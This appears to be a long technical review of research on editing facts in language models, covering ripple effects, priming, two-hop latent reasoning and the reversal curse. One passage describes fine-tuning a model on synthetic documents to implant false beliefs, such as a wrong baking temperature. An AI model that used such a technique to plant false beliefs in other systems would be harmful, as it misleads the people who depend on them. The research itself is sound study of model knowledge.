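Developers use knowledge editing to change one fact in a trained model, perhaps because it is out of date, without retraining the model from scratch. Early tests checked mainly whether the model stated the new fact and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, added tests of facts that depend on the edited one. They call changes to these dependent facts ripple effects.

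One of their edits gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six tests then check the model's other answers:

- Logical consequences: Carminowe's siblings now include Prince.
- Facts about the new sibling: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Facts that lead to Prince: the founder of Paisley Park Records now has Carminowe as a sibling.
- Other names: the edit also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson".
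- Other correct answers: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Other relations: Prince's mother stays the same.

The first four tests detect too little carry-over, and the last two detect too much. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, three methods that change a model's weights averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. Accuracy was especially low on the logical consequences of edits to well-known subjects. With the method ROME on the model GPT-J, it was 5.5% for popular subjects and 53.8% for randomly chosen ones. Popular subjects have more related facts that need to change.

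Among 200 failures of ROME on GPT-2, the model repeated its original answer in only 27%. It gave no real answer in 31% and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in 42%.

Adding the new fact to the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, gave the best overall results and beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. But *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found that models often fail to use updated facts in multi-step reasoning, even when given those facts.

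### Facts that a model can only repeat

Some of the apparent success on these tests comes from copying. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, noticed that the answer to almost a third of the test questions already appeared in the sentence stating the new fact. They separated these questions from the rest and tested several methods on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Answer should change, and is in the new sentence | Answer should change, but is not in the new sentence | Answer should stay the same |
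|---|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the sentence | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

The last column covers only questions whose answer is not in the new sentence. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could repeat the new fact but not use it, and it no longer gave many of the answers that should have stayed the same. All the scores are low partly because such a small model never knew many of the other facts it needed.

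PropMEND uses a second network that modifies each weight update. Liu and colleagues trained this network on thousands of examples in which the edited model had to answer questions about the consequences of a new fact. In a test built around well-known people, countries and companies, PropMEND scored 64.0% on consequences similar to those in its training, but only 17.7% when the entities and relations were unfamiliar. A network about twenty times as large, trained on more than seven times as many examples, raised the first score to 98.5% but left the second at 17.8%, because it had learned to carry over particular relations rather than facts in general.

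Training a model on varied text about a fact can change its related answers much more than editing its weights directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. They then gave it tasks that depend on the temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Directly editing the weights had little effect on its answers. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents about each claim usually changed them, except when the claim contradicted very basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

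These documents were based on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true. The description included some of the claim's implications, so the model may have read some of what it was tested on. Slocum and colleagues also had to mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and tag the synthetic documents, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the new claim when answering unrelated questions.

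### New facts in unrelated answers

A single short text can have a similar effect. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes in which the colour associated with joy is vermilion. Afterwards, the model was more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by comparing the word's probability before and after training:

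priming = average of P(vermilion after training) / P(vermilion before training)

The average covers many prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". Because the score is a ratio, it can be large even when the word remains unlikely. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100. In these experiments, however, the model did produce the words more often.

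The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. The best predictor of priming they found was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original context before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that level. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and showing a model a text three times during training was enough to produce it. It was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data. Priming stayed mostly within a theme, so a text about vermilion had much less effect on questions about countries than on questions about colours.

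One possible explanation is that a model has to change more to learn a surprising text. In PaLM 2, priming increased along with memorisation during the first few training steps, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. Sun and colleagues say they could not identify the mechanism.

The researchers found two ways to reduce priming. The first was to rewrite a text so that intermediate descriptions led up to the surprising word and made it more probable. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Because the researchers changed the texts themselves, this result is stronger evidence that surprise causes priming than a correlation would be. However, rewriting a text changes more than one word's probability. The second way was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming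 by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact, and nobody has explained why.

### Damage to facts about similar subjects

Priming adds a new word to answers where it does not belong. Learning new facts can also cause a model to lose correct answers about other subjects. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not decline in this way when training included only known facts.

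To find the cause, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the codes reduced it by at most 4. Names that mixed the two had intermediate effects. The damage therefore depends on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones in the model's hidden states, as well as on how many facts the model stores.

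Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a vector and training on "Bergadena is in Greece" also changes the scores for Milan:

change in Greece's score for Milan = learning rate × push towards Greece × (Bergadena · Milan)

The last term is large when the two subjects' vectors are similar, and it is close to zero when the subjects are represented by a random code. After enough such changes, Greece can replace Italy as the model's answer for Milan. Similarity between subjects also lets a model extend a new label from Paris to Munich, so it can help with one task and cause errors in another.

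A technique called self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2. It penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned the new facts almost as well. But the facts in this experiment had few consequences for one another, so it is unclear whether self-distillation would also suppress desirable carry-over.

### Changing some neighbours and not others

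An editing method has to change some related answers without changing others that may be stored close by. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the answers that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, which is newer than ROME, correctly changed more answers than ROME did but also damaged more of those that should have stayed the same. GLAME did better than ROME on both measures, so correctly changing more related answers does not always mean damaging more of the others.

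JNO, an editing method, plans the changes to a fact and its neighbours together, and rejects about 4% of edits as too risky. In the paper that introduced it, JNO got 72.1% of logical consequences right on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method. On facts about the same subject that should not change, the scores were 72.4% and 58.7%. However, every method in this comparison received related facts along with each edit, including ones that needed to change. The scores therefore reflect how well a method writes a consistent group of facts more than how far a single fact spreads by itself. In *SUIT* (2025), which tested single edits to popular subjects, AlphaEdit got 21% of logical consequences right and the paper's own method got 26%, although the two studies differ in other ways too.

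A model can also store new facts separately from its main weights, as *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes. After the researchers added 200 facts, the model's accuracy on questions about them rose from 0.5% to between 99.5% and 100%, and its answers to 200 other questions hardly changed. However, the researchers tested the model with the same questions they had used to write the facts, so they did not measure whether it could answer reworded questions or draw conclusions from the stored facts.

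## Chaining two facts through a shared entity

John Lennon performed the song "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. A model that can state both facts may still fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". This is a two-hop question, and the bridge entity that links its two facts is Lennon, whom the prompt does not name. Knowledge editing can change one fact without producing its ripple effects, which are the changes that should follow in related facts. Many of these missed changes are to the answers to two-hop questions, such as what the professions of Prince's siblings are.

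The answer here follows necessarily from the two facts, unlike the claim that Raul speaks French, which relies on a rule with exceptions. The errors must therefore come from how the model looks up the two facts and connects them.

### Two lookups in one pass

A model that writes no intermediate steps must find the bridge entity and look up the bridge's attribute in a single pass through its layers, before producing the first token of its answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether describing Wonder, rather than someone else, made his name more prominent in the model's hidden states, and whether strengthening that signal helped the model use what it knew about his mother. For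 some kinds of relation, they found signs of both steps in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first step. Larger models were better at finding the bridge but no better at using it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where in the model the two steps happen. They copied a hidden state into a separate prompt that makes the model describe a series of names, then checked whom or what it described. Across six models, copying the state at the last word of the description, such as "Imagine", made the model describe the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly when the state came from an early layer. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer around layer 14 when the model answered correctly.

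The order matters because a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the bridge appears at layer 12, but the model can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 8 to 10, the model can't use the bridge for that lookup. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average when the model got the question wrong. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 12 instead of layer 9.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and reran the model from there, so that layers it had already passed could process the later state. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered incorrectly, at least one such move produced the right answer. This is a generous estimate of how many failures occur because the model identifies the bridge entity too late, since a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers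 worked.

### Facts missing from the upper layers

Pretrained models are trained on so much text that researchers can't tell which facts it already combines. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, therefore trained an eight-layer model from scratch on an invented world with 2,000 entities and 20 random facts about each. The training data contained all 40,000 single facts and many composed facts, each of which links the start of a two-fact chain to its end without naming the entity in between. The researchers kept 5% of the single facts out of these composed facts.

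The model learned its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly, even when the single facts they relied on had been used in other composed facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these questions was almost perfect. Researchers call such late improvement grokking. But the model still scored zero after 2 million steps on chains made from the 5% of facts it had seen only on their own.

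Wang and colleagues explain both results by how many facts the model has to store. With 7.2 composed facts for every single fact outside the set-aside group, there are 273,600 composed facts, and the model can handle them in two ways:

Memorising every chain: 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 facts

Looking up two facts in turn: at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 facts

Training favours the more efficient solution in the long run, partly because it penalises large weights. The second solution needs up to two copies of each fact because the lower layers look up the first hop and the upper layers look up the second. But training pushes the model to store a fact in the upper layers only if some composed fact in the training data uses it as a second hop. None of them uses the set-aside 5%, so the model finds the bridge but has no copy of the second fact to look up in the remaining layers.

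The same researchers found that their models could compare two entities even when the relevant facts had never appeared in a comparison during training. Comparing also requires two facts, but the model can look up both at the same time.

Researchers disagree about what prolonged training changes. Wang and colleagues think that a model mostly memorises whole chains before it groks. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that models that reuse the same weights in several layers follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking on familiar kinds of chains. On this account, the path forms early, and further training connects more of the memorised facts to it.

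Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two hops separately. Their model eventually answered questions whose first hop used a set-aside fact, but it never learned to answer those whose second hop did. They argue that training on single facts teaches the upper layers only to pass an answer to the output. When the model learns that Lennon's spouse is Ono, the lower layers have already produced "Ono" before the upper layers are involved. In a two-hop question that ends with this fact, the upper layers receive "Lennon" and have to look up his spouse.

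Two results support this account. A single matrix closely reproduced what the upper layers did with single facts, but not what they did at the start of a second hop. Training only the upper layers to look up the set-aside facts from hidden states, without any new two-hop examples, substantially raised accuracy on the questions that had failed.

### What the training text has to contain

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used text closer to natural language than separate lists of single and composed facts. They extended the invented biographies from *Physics of Language Models* by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy, so they could ask for the birthday of someone's friend. Everyone had an ordinary biography, but only one group also appeared in composed statements during pretraining. The researchers then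 fine-tuned small GPT-2 models on questions about some of that group and tested the models on the rest of the group and on everyone else.

Without composed statements in pretraining, a model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly and about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers tried nine ways of adding further statements. These are the main results for people who had appeared in them:

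| Added to the pretraining text | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| Composed sentences that name the bridge | 2% |
| Composed sentences that leave the bridge out | 54% |
| Composed facts written as triples, without the bridge | 71% |
| Sentences and triples, both with and without the bridge | 76% |

Naming the bridge did not help by itself, probably because the model could then predict the answer from a name in the text and was not trained to find the bridge internally. Accuracy was 1% or 2% for people who had never appeared in composed statements, regardless of what the researchers added.

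Even the 76% may involve little reasoning. The composed statements covered the same people as the test questions, so the model may have learned direct links between a person and their friend's birthday. Karmim and colleagues favour this interpretation. Their largest model had only 774 million parameters, and they used it only to check that size alone did not solve the problem. The friends of people in the unexposed group were also unexposed, so the experiment can't show which hop failed.

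In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) got an ordinary transformer to combine facts it had only seen individually. They repeated each fact with a meaningless placeholder token, which moved the fact's relation to the position that the second relation occupies in a two-hop question. In an invented world of 200 entities, the model eventually combined all the set-aside facts correctly.

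The method failed when training included no composed facts, and also when only the set-aside facts appeared in the new format. The model apparently had to learn how to compose from some facts and then needed a shared format to apply the skill to others. Ordinary transformers can therefore avoid the failure that Wang and colleagues found. However, the placeholder relies on the fixed positions of an artificial language, and natural sentences have no fixed place for the second relation.

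### Running the same layers twice

A more direct solution is to let the model reuse its lower layers. A looped model passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, so a fact stored in any of these layers is available for both hops.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on an invented world the same size as Wang and colleagues', with 40,000 single facts and 273,600 composed ones. Their four-layer model never learned to chain the set-aside facts when it ran through its layers once. It learned to chain them after about 7,000 rounds of training with two passes, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, never learned to chain them.

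The looped models learned in three stages. They first memorised the training data, then learned to answer new questions about familiar combinations, and only much later chained the set-aside facts. In the ordinary eight-layer model, the researchers could read the correct bridge entity from the hidden states even for set-aside facts, so the second hop was what failed.

Looped models could also answer questions with more hops than any in their training data when they ran more passes at test time. But too many passes made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking, and this limits how much extra passes can lengthen a chain.

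These experiments trained models to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that this difference matters. The training data described two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 single facts, but included composed sentences about only one. The test questions were about two-hop facts in the other world.

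An eight-layer ordinary model, a looped model and an earlier improved version of the looped model each answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly. The looped model's failure may not contradict Kohli and colleagues, because training here included only two composed sentences for each single fact in the first world, rather than about seven. Zhang and Chen say looped models can succeed when the ratio of composed sentences to single facts is much higher.

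They then built a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction of the bridge into the vector that normally represents that entity as an input token. The second pass can then look up the bridge as if the prompt had named it. When the researchers trained these models only on final answers, two of the three variants answered almost every question about the second world.

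Training on every token undid much of this, and one of the two successful variants now answered none of the questions. In a sentence such as "Anna's mother's birthplace is Rome", the words "Anna's mother" refer to the bridge entity, but the model has to predict "birthplace" next. In this variant, the hidden state that should have identified the mother had to predict the relation instead.

The other variant found the bridge using a separate set of hidden states that did not have to predict the next token. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average over six runs and then declined, ending between 14% and 86%. Adjusting the training targets raised the average peak to 93%, but accuracy still fell afterwards. Throughout the decline, the model could recall both single facts and got worse only at the second hop. Ordinary language-model training may therefore teach a model to chain facts and later weaken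 that ability, though the evidence comes from very small models and an artificial language.

### One new fact and one old one

Large pretrained models might have learned a general way of chaining facts that these small models lack. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, using invented facts about marriages and birthplaces, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question and its answer. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243.

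The models learned the individual facts but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse directly. The two models whose probabilities could be checked gave the correct city no higher probability than a random city from the other answers.

Two attempts to fix this also failed. The first trained the earlier layers on the marriages and the later layers on the birthplaces, so that the model would store the facts in the right order. The second added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge in its hidden states. The model learned to represent it on the training questions but not on new ones.

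The layer experiment is evidence that storage order can't be the whole explanation. Also, if the model stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the form of the bridge also contributes to the failure. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent "Hay" as an output word, but to look up Hay's birthplace, it needs to represent "Hay" as an input word.

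Models did chain facts in two easier conditions. They sometimes succeeded when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document, and they succeeded when both were in the prompt. The first result is weaker evidence of composition, because a document containing Russ, Hay and Showing lets the model link Russ to Showing directly.

The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of about 20 facts each, the model learned over 99% of the invented facts and correctly answered about 65% of questions about the real facts and about 20% of the two-hop questions, which required both. It can't have memorised the two-hop answers, because Nadia is invented. Since it knew only about 65%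 of the real facts, it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could have combined.

Balesni and colleagues found this difference surprising and did not explain it. The results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest one reason. If a fact had never been combined with another in training, their model could use it only as the first hop. Web text probably describes Scala in many indirect ways, which would give a model practice at using facts about Scala as the second hop, but it gives no such practice for Hay. This would also explain why Feng and colleagues' models could infer a new person's language from a well-known city.

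### Writing the bridge in a readable form

A model often fails to combine a newly learned fact with another fact, even when the entity they share is familiar. Suppose a model has learned by fine-tuning that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. Asked for her country's head of state, it may name that of her previous country. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) attributes this to the difference between "Japan" as a word to output and Japan as a country the model is reading about.

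Shi compared two hidden states at the same layer. The first, h, comes from the end of a phrase such as "her country of citizenship" in the fine-tuned model. The second, e, comes from the original model reading "This is about Japan". The distance between them is:

distance = |h − e|² / |e|²

A distance of zero means the two states are identical. In Qwen2.5 7B, the typical distance at layer 24 of 28 was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 afterwards. The model had learned to output "Japan", but the input to the part that performs the second lookup was no more like Japan than before.

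Shi then replaced h with e in models trained by existing methods and changed nothing else. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 54%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the form of the bridge causes many of the failures.

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, adds the distance to the quantity that fine-tuning tries to reduce. A further term keeps the same relation unchanged for a few other people. The method uses no two-hop questions. Here are the results on 213 questions in which the new fact comes first and an old fact second, together with those for CaKE, an editing method that trains on practice questions:

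| Facts and method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before any change | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New fact, CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| New fact, LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

With LEGIBLE, the models chained new facts more often than they had chained the original ones. The practice questions in CaKE did not help with these chains, which suggests that the models already had the necessary reasoning ability. Balesni and colleagues had tried two versions of a training objective that targeted the right part of the model, but one pushed the bridge towards an output word and the other towards an input vector. Neither did better than ordinary fine-tuning in Shi's tests.

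LEGIBLE works only if the original model has already learned the bridge, because that model has to supply e. The original model can't supply a useful e for Hay, so the case of two invented facts remains unsolved.

### Right answers without composition

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without chaining the two facts. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Chaining would mean combining her birth year, 1984, with the fact that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model could also answer "United States" because Johansson's name often appears near that phrase in its training text, or because it is a common answer when a sentence calls for a country. For an American born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games, these shortcuts would still produce "United States", which would be false.

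Biran and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts by testing each model with part of the question missing. If it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or to "The spouse of the performer is", they dropped the question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues went further in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, which they used as a substitute for the models' private training data. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier test could be answered using shortcuts.

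Researchers ran the SOCRATES test, which contains 7,232 questions, on 41 models and counted only cases in which a model knew both facts individually. The best models were right over 80% of the time when the shared entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. The best score was only about 6% when the shared entity was a year.

An average over these questions would mean little, because 6,975 of them have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. The high score for countries therefore comes from a small set of questions. Still, the difference is too large to ignore, and it is consistent with the finding that the bridge was readable from the hidden states more often in the kinds of question that models answered well. A country is usually prominent in a model's representation of a person or place, as the work on linear relation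 maps found, but a birth year may not be.

### What the wrong answers look like

Most of these studies count the wrong answers but don't describe them. Shi gives a partial breakdown for models that had learned a new fact through ordinary fine-tuning or CaKE. In 25% to 56% of errors, depending on the model and method, the model answered with the bridge, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. It had completed the first hop and stopped. Readers should notice these errors easily because the answer is the wrong kind of thing, such as a country instead of a person.

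A wrong answer based on the old bridge is harder to notice because it names a real head of state, that of the woman's previous country, and would have been correct before the edit. Shi found that after ordinary fine-tuning, the hidden state for the bridge was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of cases, which may explain why models give such answers. But Shi does not report how many wrong answers came from the old country, and some matched neither country.

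Shortcuts should produce a third kind of error, in which the answer is of the right type and strongly associated with the subject but has the wrong relation to it, such as "United States" for the American born in 1988. None of these studies counted such errors.

### How far current models get

Models have become much better at chaining facts without written steps. One test uses questions that link facts through a number, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. There are many possible answers, and the two facts rarely appear together, so guessing and memorisation help little. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro did little or no better than chance.

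Gemini 3 Pro's scores depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no useful information but give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without them, it scored 46% and 18%. Users can't fully switch off the model's reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden steps inflated its results.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models under tighter controls. They built chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed those that offered an obvious way to skip a step. They switched reasoning off and used a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

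When the prompt supplied the facts using invented names, so the models could not rely on memory, all three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. The prompt also contained 16 other chains using the same relations, so the models had to follow the right one. At six hops, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two were at chance. With real names, which let the models use both the prompt and their memory, six-hop accuracy ranged from 36% to 71%.

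Facts in the prompt are easier to combine because the model does not have to retrieve them from particular layers, but models still have to learn how to combine them. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* gave models statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann" and asked for Bob's birth year. With three years to choose from, the best 8-billion-parameter models were right about half the time, compared with 33% for guessing. These models had been trained on a trillion tokens but not further trained as assistants.

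GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from OpenAI, can follow longer chains from memory. In a small set of 24 handwritten prompts, it never did worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and often did much better. Four of the prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was always the one whose name is on a certain airport, but each version described the city more indirectly:

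| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These percentages come from 20 to 50 attempts at each prompt, so they show what Astra can do on particular questions rather than how often it succeeds in general. Astra's accuracy fell as the description became more indirect, although it had presumably learned that Einstein was born in Ulm. Astra apparently uses a looped design, which could explain the improvement because it would let the model try more than once to retrieve a fact from the same layers. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general ability, and the results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

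### What written steps change

Chain of thought removes both obstacles inside the model. Once a model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is part of its input, so it is available from the first layer of the next pass. The model can then use all its layers to look up Lennon's spouse, and "Lennon" has the same form as in a question that names him.

Writing out the steps helped most in the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, where the models that were at chance on two invented facts without them did well on the same questions with them. On SOCRATES, models scored much higher when they wrote out the steps, and their scores depended less heavily on whether the bridge was a country or a year. Scores with written steps also rose clearly with model size, while scores without them rose only slightly.

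Models can still get a chain wrong when they write out the steps. *Omanic* (2026) tested several models on multi-step questions and checked each step separately. When the models answered directly, they got only about 60% of the questions right, even among those where they could answer every step by itself. Writing out the steps reduced errors at every point in the chain, but later steps still failed more often than earlier ones. One likely reason is that a false bridge carries over to the next step. If the model writes the wrong performer, it can correctly name that person's spouse and still give a false answer. A reader can find the wrong name in the written steps, but not from the answer alone.

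## Reversing a relation

Many models that have read that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can't name Pfeiffer's son. Reversing a relation looks easier than chaining because it takes only one fact instead of two. Models also reverse statements that should not be reversed, for example by treating "all dogs are animals" as if it meant "all animals are dogs".

### Three kinds of relation

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, define the inverse of a relation R as the relation that holds from x to y exactly when R holds from y to x:

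(x, inverse of R, y) ⇔ (y, R, x)

Every relation has an inverse in this sense. Swapping the two names but keeping the relation word is a different matter, and the result depends on the relation:

- A symmetric relation is its own inverse. If Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann.
- Some relations have an inverse with its own name. If Ann is Bob's parent, then Bob is Ann's child. Keeping the word "parent" would make the reversed statement false, because nobody is the parent of their own parent. Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, call relations of this kind antisymmetric.
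- A statement about all members of a kind does not support its own reversal. "All dogs are animals" implies only that some animals are dogs.

The verb "is" appears both in statements that can be reversed and in statements that can't. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" can be reversed because only one person fits the description, while "Valentina Tereshkova was a cosmonaut" can't because many people have been cosmonauts.

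### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure to reverse a learned fact in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact had 30 wordings. The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts are reversible.

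When the description had come first in training, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first, it was correct 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Changing the model size, the training settings or the amount of data did not improve the reverse results.

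In a second test, which used real people, GPT-4 correctly named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent in each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers kept only the pairs where GPT-4 had correctly named the parent. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. However, Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

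Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure independently and published it a few days later in another part of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause. In May 2024, they found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed at this kind of search.

### Why the order of the names matters

Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises this probability:

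P(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

The reversed question depends on a different one:

P(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is)

The model reads from left to right, so when it had to predict "Tom Cruise" in training, Pfeiffer's name had not yet appeared. Training on the sentence therefore changes what the model predicts after his name but not after hers. In the one-layer theory of implication, the two directions correspond to separate entries in the table W, and training on the sentence raises only one of them. Hanlin Zhu and others proved in 2024 that, in a similar one-layer model, the probability of the correct reversed answer never rises above chance.

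Another possible explanation is that models do not learn how "father" relates to "son". To separate the two explanations, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models on statements such as "A is the father of B". The best models correctly answered over 95% of questions such as "Who is the son of A?", which require the inverse relation but keep the names in the same order. Accuracy was far lower on questions such as "Who is the father of B?", which use the relation stated in the text but reverse the names. Reversing the names also lowered accuracy for symmetric relations such as "friend". The difference almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

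If models fail at reversals because they weren't trained to predict A from B, adding that training should help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words in the training text and had models fill them in. After this training, BERT-Large got 86.4% of reversals right on the invented celebrities, and Gemma-3 4B got 45.0%. Both scored zero when the researchers never hid the name that answered the reversed question. Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. Their hidden states for the two were far apart, and the researchers found no consistent linear step from one to the other.

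Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order, get this practice in ordinary training. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain why practice on "[hidden] is B" can carry over to "B is [hidden]". In their one-layer model, B contributes this much to the score of A:

contribution = attention to B × stored link from B to A

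Word order affects attention but not the stored link, so both prompts can use the same link. But this does not always happen in practice. *DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's performance also collapsed on direct reversals.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

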